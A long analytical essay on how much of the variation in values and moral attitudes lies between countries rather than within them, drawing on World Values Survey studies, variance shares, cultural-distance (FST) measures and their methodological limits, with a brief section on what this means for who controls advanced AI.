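The pair furthest apart on trust in science was India and Libya. On a ten-point scale, Indians averaged 6.05 and Libyans 8.92, a gap of 1.6 standard deviations and an overlap of 42%. Hanel and colleagues point out that people in both countries, and in all the other 58, still scored above the middle of the scale on average, so in their view everyone trusts science. For this reason they also use a second measure, the gap between two groups' medians as a percentage of the length of the scale. For India and Libya it is 37%. They call two groups more different than similar only if the overlap is below 50% and the median gap above 50%. Only 274 of almost 42,000 comparisons met both conditions, although all 274 were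 between countries. (The lowest overlap on any variable was 6%, for sexual morality.)

This definition of difference is very demanding. On a ten-point scale, two medians must be more than 4.5 points apart to count as different, but two electorates can vote in opposite directions with a gap of a fraction of a point. An overlap of 84% corresponds to a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations, so if one country splits evenly on a question, the other splits 66 to 34. It does not mean that 84% of people agree. If answers in India and Libya formed bell curves of equal width, the average Libyan would trust science more than about 95% of Indians do.

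Hanel and colleagues also found that countries were less alike than any other groups they compared. The average overlap was about 90% between religious denominations, 96% between income groups, education groups and age groups, and 97% between women and men. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) confirms this order with a different method, comparing the answers of WVS groups that differ in one characteristic at a time. Excluding ties, groups from different countries differed more than groups of different genders in about 92% of comparisons, and more than groups with different levels of education in about 82%.

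These results seem to contradict the claim that class and occupation matter more than country, partly because the studies measured different things. Taras and colleagues compared averages of distinct groups, such as students and managers, on attitudes to hierarchy and competition at work. The WVS covers more subjects and samples entire populations. It also records income relative to the respondent's own country, so a poor Norwegian and a poor Nigerian fall into the same income group, and differences between rich and poor societies appear as differences between countries. For values in general, the WVS comparison is the better guide. Nationality explains only a modest share of the variation, but more than the other characteristics that surveys routinely record.

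### Changing answers and unusual samples

A single survey cannot distinguish lasting disagreement between people in the same country from answers that would be different next year. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* followed 10,860 people over 11 years. Depending on the value type, only 45–59% of the variance came from differences between people, and the rest came from changes in the same person's answers from one survey to another. Conformity was the most stable value type and hedonism the least.

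Counting only the lasting differences between compatriots would raise the between-country share. If the Dutch figures held everywhere and national averages stayed the same, a share of 12% would become 19–23%, and a share of 2% would become about 4%. This adjustment probably goes too far for predicting who would win a vote, because some of the Dutch respondents really did change their minds, and a vote counts what people want on the day. The adjusted figures are more relevant to how many lasting outlooks a country contains.

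Careless answers are part of the problem, which affects some questionnaires less than others. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a scoping review from January 2026, found that the Portrait Values Questionnaire gave the most consistent results of the instruments for Schwartz's values. Results are consistent when people who agree with one question about a value also agree with the others. The WVS has only one portrait for each value type, so its scores are probably less reliable.

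Many of the respondents were also not typical of their countries. Fischer and Schwartz's data for their largest set of countries came from students and teachers, and the samples that Taras and colleagues pooled had an average age of 28.9 and an average of 14.1 years of education. Such samples leave out people like elderly farmers and unschooled labourers, whose values may differ most from those of their compatriots. Leaving them out makes people within a country look too similar. But students in Nigeria and Portugal may also resemble each other more than Nigerians and Portuguese in general do, which would make countries look too similar, and it is hard to tell which effect is larger. However, Fischer and Schwartz reached the same conclusion when they included representative samples of adults, and Hanel and colleagues found high overlap in representative samples, both in the WVS and in a second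 data set of 54,082 people from 29 European countries.

### When the same value means different things

Many people are sure that values differ greatly between countries, even though the measured differences are small. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) mentions a survey in which three quarters of people in Ontario felt that Muslim immigrants had fundamentally different values from their own. Prejudice may be part of the reason. People may also share abstract values but apply them differently, and their neighbours may notice those differences.

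Turks rate equality as highly as people in other European countries do, but they support gender equality less. In most of Europe, people who care more about equality in the abstract also tend to care more about equality between men and women. In Turkey, the relationship is slightly negative. The abstract ratings alone would therefore make Turkey and other European countries appear to agree about equality.

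To test the idea more widely, the researchers asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe situations in which particular values mattered. They covered 23 values, including freedom, obedience and social justice. Some typical situations differed between countries, but answers also varied widely within each country. In a second study, 677 participants could match such examples to the values behind them, even when only people from another country had given those examples. This supports the view that the values mean much the same in all three countries.

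Hanel's thesis, which includes these studies and some follow-ups, concludes that variation within countries was greater than variation between them, even for the concrete examples. This is a reasonable but limited defence of the survey results. The participants were mostly upper-middle-class students in three regions. They also described what a value brought to mind, which is easier to agree on than what to do when values conflict.

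People may not have thought much about their abstract values. Hanel describes experiments by Maio and Olson in which participants gave more than twice as many reasons for liking or disliking drinks as for holding values such as equality. Their support for a value also fell when they encountered arguments against it, unless they had already had a chance to develop arguments for it. If someone's commitment to equality is partly a habit of approving of the word, a high rating is weak evidence of how that person would use power.

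### Response styles and comparable scales

People also use rating scales differently. One respondent might give nearly everything a 5 or 6 out of 6 and another rarely go above 4, even though both care most about security and least about power. If such habits differ between countries, they will produce false differences in national averages. GESIS therefore recommends centring the ratings of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which means subtracting the respondent's own average from each answer. If the first person gives security a 6 with an average of 5, and the second gives it a 4 with an average of 3, both have a centred score of +1. But if people in one country really care more about everything, centring removes that difference too.

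Translation causes a related problem. Suppose a portrait describes someone who always follows the rules, and in one language the phrase sounds closer to "slavishly". Everyone who reads that version may rate themselves a point lower, and two countries with identical values will then have averages a point apart. Statisticians test for this by checking *measurement invariance*, which has three levels:

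1. *Configural* invariance means that the same questions go together in every country.
2. *Metric* invariance means that a given increase in the underlying value raises the answers by the same amount everywhere.
3. *Scalar* invariance means that people who hold a value equally strongly give the same answers everywhere.

The questionnaire in the example can pass the first two tests and still fail the third, scalar invariance, which is difficult to establish but necessary for comparing national averages. *Testing for Approximate Measurement Invariance of Human Values* applied a more lenient test, which allows small differences between countries, to 274,447 respondents from 15 European countries over six rounds of surveys. The group of values combining self-direction with stimulation passed in almost every round, as did the group covering the pursuit of success and power. Only some of the countries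 were comparable on concern for others and on the group that includes security, conformity and tradition. So even within Europe, the averages are less trustworthy for the group that contains conformity, the type of value on which Fischer and Schwartz thought national cultures might really differ.

Defenders of the low shares can reasonably reply that some distortions make countries look more different than they are. The observed variance between countries is the sum of the true variance, the variance of the distortions, and twice the covariance of the two. Suppose the true variance is 8 and translation adds distortions with a variance of 4. If the distortions are uncorrelated with the true differences, the observed variance is 12, and the true share is lower than the surveys suggest.

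The answer fails if the distortions go in the opposite direction to the true differences. This would happen if people judged themselves against their compatriots, which psychologists call a *reference-group effect*. A woman who phones her parents every week may consider herself very dutiful in a country where most people call once a month, and rather neglectful in one where most call every day. If everyone judges themselves this way, two countries can have the same average score for dutifulness even though people in one are more dutiful.

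Fischer and Schwartz ruled out response styles and reference-group effects as explanations for their results. They also used several instruments, which makes it less likely that one way of asking produced the low shares. People make different kinds of mistakes when they rate an abstract word than when they compare themselves with a described person.

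## Surveys of moral and political attitudes

Nationality usually matters more when surveys ask about specific issues, such as divorce, worship or immigration, than when they ask about personal values, but how much more depends on the subject. About 31% of the variation in answers to questions about sexuality lies between countries, well above the usual figures for personal values, compared with only 9% for questions about science and technology.

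### Shares by subject

Both figures come from Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, in the *Journal of Cross-Cultural Psychology*. They calculated the between-country share for 243 questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey (WVS), using the answers of 87,882 people in 59 countries. They then grouped the questions by subject, first using the WVS's own sections and then asking 20 judges, all graduates from English-speaking countries, to assign them to seven subjects. A question counted only if at least 60% of the judges agreed on its subject.

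The table gives the average share for six of the judges' subjects. The last column uses the earlier bell-curve model to show how a question that divides humanity evenly would split the vote in a country one between-country standard deviation from the world average.

| Subject | Between-country share | Vote in such a country |
|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | 31% | 75 to 25 |
| Religion | 26% | 72 to 28 |
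| Migration | 17% | 67 to 33 |
| Corruption | 17% | 67 to 33 |
| Economic values | 13% | 65 to 35 |
| Science and technology | 9% | 62 to 38 |

Palikot and colleagues describe views on the seventh subject, gender, as fairly similar across countries.

People disagree a great deal about incomes and state ownership. The share for economic values is low because a single country contains most of that disagreement. People within a country also disagree about sexuality and religion, but on these subjects one country is a much poorer guide to the balance of opinion worldwide.

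Grouping the questions by the WVS's own sections gives a similar order. Religious values and views of other groups, such as whether one would mind having immigrants as neighbours, have shares above 15%. Trust has a share of 11%, and the qualities people want children to have are below 10%. Economic values are also below 10%, compared with 13% in the judges' grouping, so a subject's average depends somewhat on which questions it includes.

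People almost everywhere say that family is important in their lives, and the between-country share for that question is extremely low. The share is high for the question about the importance of religion.

None of the shares exceeded 50%, so differences between compatriots always accounted for at least half of the variation. This offers limited reassurance, because with a share of 50%, the country in the table's last column would still vote 84 to 16.

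### How far to trust the ranking

Palikot and colleagues repeated the analysis in several ways. A second statistical method ranked the questions almost identically (the correlation was 0.98), but a close match was almost inevitable because both methods compare variation between groups with variation within them. The ranking also changed little when they grouped people by seven broad cultural zones, 791 regions or 3,524 towns and villages instead of by country. Some of this similarity is also automatic, because people who live in the same town also live in the same country.

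Changing the set of countries made a much bigger difference. Adding the European Values Study expanded the data to 147,260 people in 88 countries but left only 139 questions. The new shares correlated with the old ones at just 0.60, so one set predicts only about a third of the variation in the other. The 31% for sexuality therefore applies to the 59 countries in the original set, and another selection could give a noticeably different figure. Palikot and colleagues preferred the smaller set because the larger one contains so many Western countries.

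Some of the questions also ask about conditions in the respondent's country rather than values. The World Values Survey asks how corrupt the country is and how likely people are to be held accountable for bribery. A Norwegian and a Nigerian could give opposite answers to both even if they disapprove of bribery equally strongly. Several migration questions ask whether immigrants raise crime or unemployment in the respondent's country, and the true answer may vary by country. The 17% figures for corruption and migration therefore mix differences in values with differences in circumstances. This matters less for sexuality and religion, where most questions ask what people believe, do or approve of.

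### Students in 30 countries

Saucier, Kenner and colleagues (2015), in *Cross-cultural differences in a global “survey of world views”*, found a similar pattern with different questions. In 2012 they recruited 8,883 people, almost all of them students, in 33 countries that together hold about two thirds of the world's population. Lecturers handed out flyers with a login code, and students who completed the online survey received about 20 dollars. The analysis covers 30 of these countries because the other three samples were very small.

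The survey had 281 items from 17 sources, including questionnaires on religion, nationalism, family life and personality. Country accounted for 12% of the variance in the average item. The averages for particular sources were:

- 34% for religious belief and practice
- 23% for ethnonationalism, meaning loyalty to a people defined by its ancestry, language and religion
- 16% for family values
- 12% for moral foundations, a set of basic moral concerns
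- 8% for Schwartz's personal values
- 7% for personality

Many of the items for which country accounted for a large share of the variance concern power and law. Country accounted for 33% of the variance in views on whether religion should have the leading role in civil affairs, 28% in views on whether tough leaders should silence troublemakers and restore traditional values, 21% in belief in the superiority of one's own ethnic group, and 20% in the view that war can be sacred.

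The family questions help explain the WVS result on the importance of family. Students in different countries differed considerably over whether the father should be the head of the family and whether the mother should accept his decisions (22% for both). People can agree almost everywhere that family matters and still disagree about who should be in charge of it. These differences also seem to conflict with the finding that views on gender are fairly similar across countries, but the WVS questions are mostly about women in politics, jobs and universities, and attitudes to authority at home may vary more.

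Saucier and colleagues also included statements about customs in the respondent's society, such as whether children live with their parents until they marry (31%). Respondents may report a custom without approving of it.

Some of the variation probably comes from differences in how people use rating scales. When the researchers adjusted for this by rescaling every respondent's answers to the same mean and spread, the average for religion fell from 34% to 26% and the average for ethnonationalism from 23% to 18%. They think this adjustment usually overcorrects, but religion and ethnonationalism ranked at or near the top with or without it.

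Religion may come first because it is easier to measure, a possibility that is harder to rule out. The two items with the largest shares, both 39%, asked how often respondents attended services and how often they prayed, meditated or studied scripture in private. "Once a week" means the same everywhere, while reference-group effects could hide real differences between countries on vaguer questions. But several items about religious belief used ordinary agreement scales and still had shares above 30%, so the subject itself seems to matter too.

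Saucier and colleagues considered whether students might be more divided over religion than other people are. They point out that in the nationally representative samples Fischer and Schwartz analysed, country accounted for 30% of the variation in how important God was in people's lives. The result for religion therefore does not seem to depend on using students.

### Moral foundations and moral concern

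The moral foundations in Saucier's survey come from a theory that people judge right and wrong by five main criteria: care for others, fairness, loyalty, respect for authority, and purity. The share averaged 12%, but it varied between foundations. Four items on loyalty and authority reached 20%, including whether an action showed love for one's country (26%) and whether all children need to learn respect for authority (24%). No item on care or fairness reached 20%. Countries may therefore agree more about whether suffering matters than about whether obedience does.

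The questionnaire asks whether someone's being good at maths is relevant to judging right and wrong. Its designers included this question to catch careless respondents, yet country accounted for 18% of the variance in the answers, and for 14% after the adjustment for scale use. Real moral disagreement about maths is an unlikely explanation. Differences in translation, attention or familiarity with such questionnaires are more plausible, and they could also inflate country's share of the variance for serious questions. They cannot easily explain why that share is so much higher for religion than for personality, since the same respondents answered both sets of questions in the same survey.

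Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues (2023), in *Moral expansiveness around the world*, measured how widely people extend moral concern. They asked 6,665 people at 41 universities in 36 countries to place 30 people, groups, animals and parts of nature inside or outside a set of circles. Each placement scored from 0 (outside the moral boundary) to 3 (the inner circle), so a person's total could range from 0 to 90. The average total was about 46, and only 4.0% of the variance lay between countries. At that share, a country one between-country standard deviation above the world average would have only 58% of its people above the world median.

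It is hard to tell from the total whom or what people care about. Suppose two students both score 45. One puts fifteen of the human entries in the inner circle and leaves out all animals and nature. The other puts family and friends in the inner circle, along with every animal, plant and ecosystem, and leaves out all other humans. They would divide resources very differently despite having the same total. Countries could likewise have the same average total but differ in how much their people care about foreigners or animals, and the 4.0% figure does not rule this out.

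The choice of samples may also have lowered the figure. England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland were counted as separate samples, and the United States and Canada had two each. If those samples resembled one another, including them reduced the average difference between groups. All participants also came from universities, where people may hold more similar views about outsiders and animals than the general population does.

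### Is homosexuality justifiable?

A single percentage can conceal much of the variation in a country's answers. For example, the World Values Survey asks respondents to rate homosexuality from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10 ("always justifiable"). The table groups the published response counts for Jordan and Australia (both surveyed in 2018) and the United States (2017). The figures are unweighted, so they can differ by a few percentage points from national estimates.

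| Answer | Jordan | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (never justifiable) | 89.5% | 17.1% | 11.0% |
| 2 to 4 | 6.7% | 8.2% | 5.5% |
| 5 to 7 | 2.5% | 25.0% | 21.6% |
| 8 to 10 | 0.6% | 48.0% | 58.9% |
| No answer or don't know | 0.7% | 1.7% | 3.0% |

The average answer is 1.3 in Jordan and 7.4 in Australia. If the world consisted of just these two countries, with equal populations, 63% of the variance would lie between them. So the between-country share can be far above 50% for a pair of countries, even though it never was across all 59 countries.

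People also disagree more within Australia, where the variance is about 10, than within Jordan, where it is about 1. The between-country share uses the average of the two variances, which is far from both. Australians span nearly the full range of opinion on this question, with 11% at the bottom of the scale and 46% at the very top. In Jordan, only seven of the 1,203 people sampled answered 8 or higher. If the sample is accurate, that view is extremely rare in Jordan but still held by tens of thousands of adults.

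Other countries show the same asymmetry. *Justifiability of homosexuality*, from the LGBT rights data website Equaldex, counts answers of 1 to 3 as "not justifiable" and 8 to 10 as "justifiable" in 88 countries and territories. In Sweden, 80% call homosexuality justifiable and 8% reject it. In Nigeria, 2% call it justifiable and 94% reject it. In Canada 10% reject it, and in France 18% do, but under 1% in Tunisia and Libya and about 3% in Iran call it justifiable. Some countries are close to evenly split, such as Vietnam, where 24% call it justifiable and 23% reject it.

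These cut-offs are arbitrary, but they make little difference at the extremes. Our World in Data's *Share of people who think homosexuality is never or rarely justified* (2025) includes answers of 4 in the rejecting group. Using that grouping here would raise the Jordanian figure by 1 percentage point and the Australian one by 1.5.

The national percentages are enough to calculate the between-country share of variance for the accepting answer. For a yes-or-no question, this share is the variance of the national fractions who say yes divided by the total variance, which is p × (1 − p), where p is the overall fraction of people who say yes.

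1. On average, 22.8% of people in a country call homosexuality justifiable, so the total variance is 0.228 × 0.772 = 0.176.
2. The national percentages have a standard deviation of 23.4 points, so the between-country variance is 0.234² = 0.055.
3. The share is 0.055 / 0.176, or about 31%.

This is the same as the average for sexuality in the larger WVS analysis, although it uses more countries and a simplified scale. With that share, a majority calls homosexuality justifiable in 16 of the 88 countries and territories and rejects it in 49. The average counts every country equally. Weighting by population could lower it considerably, because acceptance is only 7% in China and 2% in Indonesia, according to King's College London's *A growing liberalisation* (2023).

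That study also shows how differences within one country compare with differences between countries. In the United Kingdom, 74% of people who are not religious call homosexuality justifiable, compared with 55% of religious people. Labour and Conservative voters are 17 points apart. People aged 65 and over are the least accepting age group, at 50%, but this is still higher than the overall figures for the United States (44%), Italy (35%) and Poland (22%). On this question, older Britons and religious Britons are much closer to the rest of Britain than to most of the world.

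Views on divorce differ almost as widely between countries. Among the countries King's College London compared, the share of people who call it justifiable ranges from 5% in Nigeria to 79% in Sweden. The range is much narrower for suicide, from almost nobody in Egypt to 19% in France.

The question about homosexuality does not distinguish between what people feel, what they do and what the law should allow, so some respondents who answer 1 may still oppose punishment. Others may hide their opinions, especially from an interviewer, which could distort comparisons with Australia, where people answered by post. Pew Research Center's *The Global Divide on Homosexuality Persists* (2020) also found large national differences, but its comparisons have a similar weakness. In Europe, Pew interviewed people by telephone in western countries such as Sweden and France, and face to face in eastern ones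 such as Poland and Ukraine.

Fear and politeness may exaggerate the gaps, but missing data could make them look smaller. The 2018 Egyptian survey asked about abortion and divorce but left out the question on homosexuality. If that question is most likely to be omitted where almost everyone would reject homosexuality, the countries with data will look somewhat more accepting than the world as a whole.

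### Why some subjects divide countries more

Palikot and colleagues offer three explanations for their ranking, all thought of after seeing the results. One is that older parts of human life have had more time to diverge. This fits religion and science, but raising children is older than either, and people in different countries want similar qualities in a child.

Another possible explanation is that countries differ most on matters influenced by many separate factors. Religion, for example, may depend on geography, disease and farming as well as history. The researchers admit that this does not explain the large differences in attitudes to corruption. It is also hard to test, because there is no agreed way to count the factors behind an attitude.

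Third, they suggest that people agree where evolution leaves little choice. Children die without care, so every society values family. But children can survive in many kinds of family, so societies differ over gender roles and sex. This explains more of the results than the other two suggestions. However, the distinction it draws is partly one between general and specific questions. The researchers expect that people everywhere would endorse having a fulfilling sex life if the WVS asked about it. If so, countries differ more over sexuality than over family because the survey asks about particular sexual acts but about family in general.

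Institutions may also explain part of this pattern. Churches and states have taught and enforced rules about sex and worship for centuries, and these rules differ across borders. Economic disputes often set rich against poor, or one party against another, within the same country. This would make the between-country share of variation higher for religion and sexuality than for economic values, but this explanation also needs testing on new data.

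### Which of these subjects matter for AI

If one government controlled the most powerful AI systems, it could affect how freely people everywhere live, who becomes rich and which beings receive protection. The survey evidence is most worrying on freedom, because countries differ most on questions similar to whether a government should permit conduct that its own religious majority condemns. A country whose views on economic policy were typical of the world could be far from typical on this question.

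The evidence on wealth is less direct. The WVS includes a question on whether incomes should be more equal, but most respondents probably take it to be about their own country. If AI made one country enormously rich, what that country owed the rest of the world would matter more. The survey's closest measure of views on this is perhaps its questions about immigrants, such as whether employers should favour citizens over immigrants when jobs are scarce. But somebody who wants closed borders may still support generous foreign aid.

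The low share for science and technology also has limited relevance. The WVS has six questions on the subject, including whether science makes life healthier and whether it undermines people's ideas of right and wrong. It has none on whether AI systems could deserve moral concern, whether people should use technology to change human nature, or how much weight to give people born centuries from now. Kirkland's scale covers animals and plants but not machines or future people.

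Opinions on artificial minds or altered human bodies might follow existing divisions. If they depended mainly on religion, the between-country share could be closer to the 26% for religion than to the 9% for science. But most people have probably thought little about these questions, and hasty answers vary almost at random within a country, which would make the share look low at first. It could then rise as churches, parties and governments took positions and people learned which view their own side held.

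## Studies that treat nations as the unit

Many cross-cultural researchers accept that most variation lies within countries but still treat the nation as the right unit for studying culture. They see culture as a property of groups, so a country can have one even when its members disagree. Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021), in *On “Nationology”*, compare a national culture to a gravitational field that pulls everyone who grows up in it towards a common centre. On their account, other forces also pull on people, but subcultures stay within their nation's orbit.

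### What averaging does to the numbers

The main evidence for this view comes from aggregation, or averaging many people's answers. Averaging removes most individual variation, as it did in the pooled studies of work values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that answers to a question have a variance of 100 across all people, of which 10 units lie between countries, 2 between towns in the same country and 88 between people in the same town.

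1. Among individuals, nationality accounts for 10 units out of 100, or 10%.
2. Now replace each person's answer with the average for their town. The 88 units disappear, because everyone in a town has the same score.
3. Only 12 units remain, and 10 of them lie between countries. Nationality now accounts for 83%.

With samples of 25 people per town, chance would add about 3.5 units to the variance of the town averages, and the figure would be 64%.

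Akaliyski and colleagues found this pattern in the WVS. After they averaged answers by town or region, differences between nations accounted for most of the variation. When they plotted groups from five large countries, the groups formed distinct national clusters. Ethnicity, language, religion and various demographic categories explained almost nothing beyond what nationality explained.

A high percentage for town averages does not measure how much neighbours agree. If we grouped each country's respondents by month of birth, Swedes born in March would have practically the same average as Swedes born in April, and nationality would account for nearly all the variation between such groups even if Swedes disagreed about everything. The result for towns is still informative, because people are not distributed among towns at random. Rich suburbs, university cities and farming villages could have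 differed as much as countries do, but on average they differ much less.

This matters for who holds power within a country. If groups within a country mostly share its overall leanings, a government that represents the old instead of the young, or the countryside instead of the cities, may still have values closer to those of its other citizens than to those of most of humanity. The British figures on homosexuality in the previous section are an example.

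Religion could be a major reason why countries differ even though it adds little once nationality is in the calculation. Suppose nearly everyone in one country is Muslim and nearly everyone in another is Lutheran. Nationality and religion then carry almost the same information, so whichever enters the calculation second will seem to add almost nothing.

Minkov and Hofstede published a similar analysis of regions in 2012. Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt, in *Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe*, describe its method as hierarchical clustering, which starts with every region on its own and repeatedly merges the most similar ones. The clusters often matched countries, and Minkov and Hofstede concluded that the country was still a defensible unit. Magun and colleagues object that the analysis used only regional averages and so could not measure differences between individuals.

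### Citizens as test items

Shalom Schwartz, whose ten value types most surveys of personal values use, made a related argument in 2014 that culture is a pressure a society's institutions exert on everyone who lives there. Schools praise some behaviour and courts punish other behaviour, and rebels feel this pressure as much as conformists do, even if they react differently.

Nobody can observe the pressure directly, so Schwartz compares citizens to the questions in a maths exam. One question is a poor guide to a pupil's ability, but the average over fifty is a good one. Similarly, each citizen is a poor indicator of the national culture, but the average of many is informative.

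Test designers have a formula for this. Applied to citizens, it gives the reliability of an average of n people's answers as a measure of their country's true average:

reliability = n × share / (1 + (n − 1) × share)

With a between-country share of 10%, reliability is 10% for one citizen's answer, 53% for the average of ten citizens' answers, and 99% for the average of a WVS sample of 1,200. Even with a share of 2%, at the bottom of the range for personal values, the sample average would have a reliability of 96%, so a low share doesn't mean that national averages are just noise.

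The analogy between citizens and test items works less well when citizens disagree for lasting reasons. The items in a good maths test all measure maths, and the differences between them are mostly irrelevant to maths ability. But if half of a country wants religious schools and half wants secular ones, averaging their answers gives lukewarm support for both, which is nobody's position, and removes a disagreement that is not measurement error.

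If Schwartz is right about institutions, they would also put pressure on the people who control advanced AI, including those with unusual opinions. That pressure might weaken if AI made rulers less dependent on voters, courts and officials.

### Do national differences dwarf internal ones?

Inglehart and Welzel wrote in 2010 that "cross-national differences dwarf the differences within given societies" (quoted by Magun and colleagues). Their cultural map places each country at its average position on two dimensions, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. As evidence, they pointed to an ellipse that showed the average standard deviation within countries and covered only a tiny part of the map.

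An ellipse only a fifth as wide as the map is hard to reconcile with the variance shares. Under the bell-curve model, the averages of 60 countries typically span about 4.6 between-country standard deviations. If 30% of the variance lies between countries, that span equals 2.5 standard deviations of the world population. An ellipse that extends one within-country standard deviation to each side of its centre would be 1.7 world standard deviations wide, or two thirds of the width of the map. For the ellipse to be only a fifth as wide as the map, the between-country share would have to be about 82%, and none of the 243 WVS questions in the previous section exceeded 50%. Each dimension of the map combines several questions, which cancels some individual variation and raises the share, but the increase would have to be very large.

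Magun and Rudnev had already tested the claim on Schwartz's values in Europe. The averages of European countries differed by much less than two within-country standard deviations, so their populations overlapped heavily. This result is not conclusive for all countries, because Europe is less varied than the world and the test used different questions from those behind the map. But the 84% average overlap between pairs of 60 countries, reported earlier, is also evidence against Inglehart and Welzel's claim.

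### Cultural distance

*Cultural distance* is a single number for how much two populations' answers differ across many questions. Researchers often compute it with FST, a measure from genetics. FST compares disagreement in the combined population with disagreement inside each group to find the share that lies between the groups.

To see what a given value means, suppose countries A and B have equal populations, and a third of people in A and two thirds in B answer yes to a yes-or-no question.

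1. In the combined population, half say yes. Two random people disagree 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 50% of the time.
2. Two people from the same country disagree 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 44.4% of the time.
3. FST is (50 − 44.4) / 50, or 0.11.

When two populations of equal size split evenly overall on a question, the gap between them is the square root of FST. An FST of 0.11 can therefore mean that two-thirds of one country take one side and two-thirds of the other take the opposite side, even though the number sounds small. An FST of 0.05 gives a gap of 22 percentage points, and 0.25 gives a gap of 50.

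The same FST implies a different split for a minority view. If 10% of the two countries' combined population holds a view and FST is 0.1, about 19.5% of people in one country hold it, enough to make it a significant movement, compared with about 0.5% in the other, where it is nearly invisible.

Muthukrishna and colleagues calculated cultural distances from the United States and from China, using answers given by 170,247 people in 80 countries between 2005 and 2014. They merged answer categories such as "very important" and "rather important" so that a national habit of choosing extreme answers would not count as a difference in values. This makes the distances conservative, because they leave out differences in how strongly people agree.

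| Country | Distance from the United States | Distance from China |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.026 | 0.135 |
| Great Britain | 0.046 | 0.172 |
| Brazil | 0.072 | 0.159 |
| India | 0.093 | 0.106 |
| Japan | 0.115 | 0.118 |
| Sweden | 0.115 | 0.186 |
| Nigeria | 0.130 | 0.222 |
| China | 0.150 | – |
| Vietnam | 0.182 | 0.057 |
| Egypt | 0.234 | 0.186 |

Canada is the closest country to the United States, and Egypt is the most distant. Vietnam is the closest to China, and Qatar is the most distant (0.262). On a yes-or-no question that splits Americans and Chinese evenly when the two groups are combined, the distance between the two countries would correspond to 69% support in one and 31% in the other. The published distances are averages over many questions, so the gap is wider on some and close to zero on others.

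Wealth and democracy do not predict these distances very well. Sweden is as far from the United States as Japan is, and farther than Brazil is. The distances also do not measure the direction of a difference. Sweden and Colombia are about equally far from the United States (0.115 and 0.102), yet the distance between them is 0.261, which is greater than the distance between the United States and Egypt.

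All the distances from the two countries are below 0.3. Muthukrishna and colleagues take this as consistent with earlier findings that people from different cultures have more similarities than differences. That holds for typical pairs of people, but not necessarily for majorities.

Some countries vary much more from region to region than others. The average distance between regions was 0.11 in India, 0.05 in China and 0.01 in the United States, compared with 0.09 in the European Union. With 100 respondents per region, the minimum in this analysis, chance alone would produce a distance of about 0.005, so the true American figure may be lower. On average, two Indian regions differ more from each other than India as a whole differs from the United States. A single national centre therefore describes the United States much better than it describes India.

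Cultural distance from the United States also correlates with behaviour. Until 2002, diplomats at the United Nations could ignore parking fines in New York without penalty, and those from more distant countries tended to leave more tickets unpaid (a correlation of 0.40). People in more distant countries also donated less blood and were less likely to return a lost wallet, with correlations of about −0.5. National survey averages therefore capture something that also appears in behaviour, though not necessarily values, since countries close to the United States are often rich and have effective courts and blood banks. Distance from China correlated more weakly with blood donation and not reliably with the other two, so cultural distance in general does not predict such behaviour. Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that Americans may be psychologically unusual, or that Western researchers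 have mostly studied traits that seem remarkable to them.

### Neighbouring countries and ethnic groups

Bell, Richerson and McElreath used the same statistic in 2009 to ask whether competition between groups could have made humans cooperative. Khan's *Unitary mindfulness in collective action* explains the condition they tested. Altruism can spread this way only if the group's gain divided by the individual's loss exceeds (1 − FST) / FST. For the median pair of neighbouring countries, that threshold is 14 with FST calculated from WVS answers and 312 with FST calculated from genes.

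Between neighbouring nations, the median FST works out to about 0.066 for culture and 0.003 for genes, so these nations are about twenty times as distinct in their answers as in their genes. Even so, about 93% of the variation in answers lies within countries. Bell and colleagues cautioned that modern neighbours may be a poor model for the groups in which humans evolved.

*Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg 2015), a working paper that later appeared in the *American Economic Review*, found that people's values differ more between countries than between ethnic groups within a country. It used WVS and European Values Study data from 76 countries. On average, 1.2% of the variation in a country's answers lay between its ethnic groups. When the paper treated countries as the groups, 7.4% of the variation lay between them. The highest ethnic figure, India's, was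 still below 7.4%. These figures use FST, which, as an earlier section explained, can understate differences on questions with many possible answers. The paper repeated the analysis with an index that does not have this flaw, and the figure for countries was again about six times the figure for ethnic groups.

Ethnicity still helped to predict answers to 43% of questions, compared with the 5% expected by chance, and it did so more often in South Asia (67%) than in Latin America (17%). But it predicted them weakly. Age, sex, education and income together explained 2.7% of the variation in answers to a typical question, and adding ethnicity raised this to 4.1%.

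Small differences between groups can still have serious effects. Desmet and colleagues found that civil conflict was more likely in countries where ethnic groups differed more in their values, although most of the variation lay within the groups even in those countries. Neither a country's ethnic diversity nor its overall diversity of values had much effect by itself.

Two random people from the same country gave different answers to a random question 53% of the time on average, ranging from 43% in Jordan to 60% in Zambia. Values were no more diverse in ethnically diverse countries (the correlation was −0.03). They were more diverse in democracies and rich countries, though part of the difference may arise because people in free countries are more willing to state unpopular views.

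### What an average can conceal

Two countries can have nearly the same average and very different populations. Muthukrishna and colleagues give the example of Brazil and Turkey, which score 38 and 37 on Hofstede's scale of individualism, although beliefs and values vary more overall in Brazil than in Turkey. A country of moderates can also have the same average as one split into two hostile camps.

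Demographic categories are a poor way to group people with similar values. In *Endogenous Partitions*, Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2023) instead used answers to about 200 questions to divide people in each of 81 countries into two groups, making the members of each group as similar to one another as possible. On average, this reduced the squared differences between people in the same group by 41.5%, compared with 1.3% for dividing a country into women and men and 3.0% for dividing it by education.

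In the United States, religious and moral values mostly determined the split, and economic preferences mattered little. In Nigeria, the split depended more on confidence in institutions and satisfaction with the political system. The two American groups differed more in political ideology than the groups in any other country in the study.

The 41.5% is high partly because the method selects the split that maximizes it. Cutting a single bell curve down the middle produces two halves whose difference accounts for 64% of the variance, even though the curve contains no separate camps. The figure therefore shows that a country can be divided into groups whose values differ far more than those of its women and men, or its graduates and non-graduates, but it does not prove that countries consist of two distinct peoples.

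This helps explain why the domestic groups that Akaliyski and colleagues plotted stayed so close to their national averages. Devout and secular Americans differ greatly, but both are found among women and men, the young and the old, and most ethnic groups, so each group's average mixes the two and falls near the national average. A government drawn only from people who share one set of values could be much further from that average than one drawn from a single age group or ethnicity.

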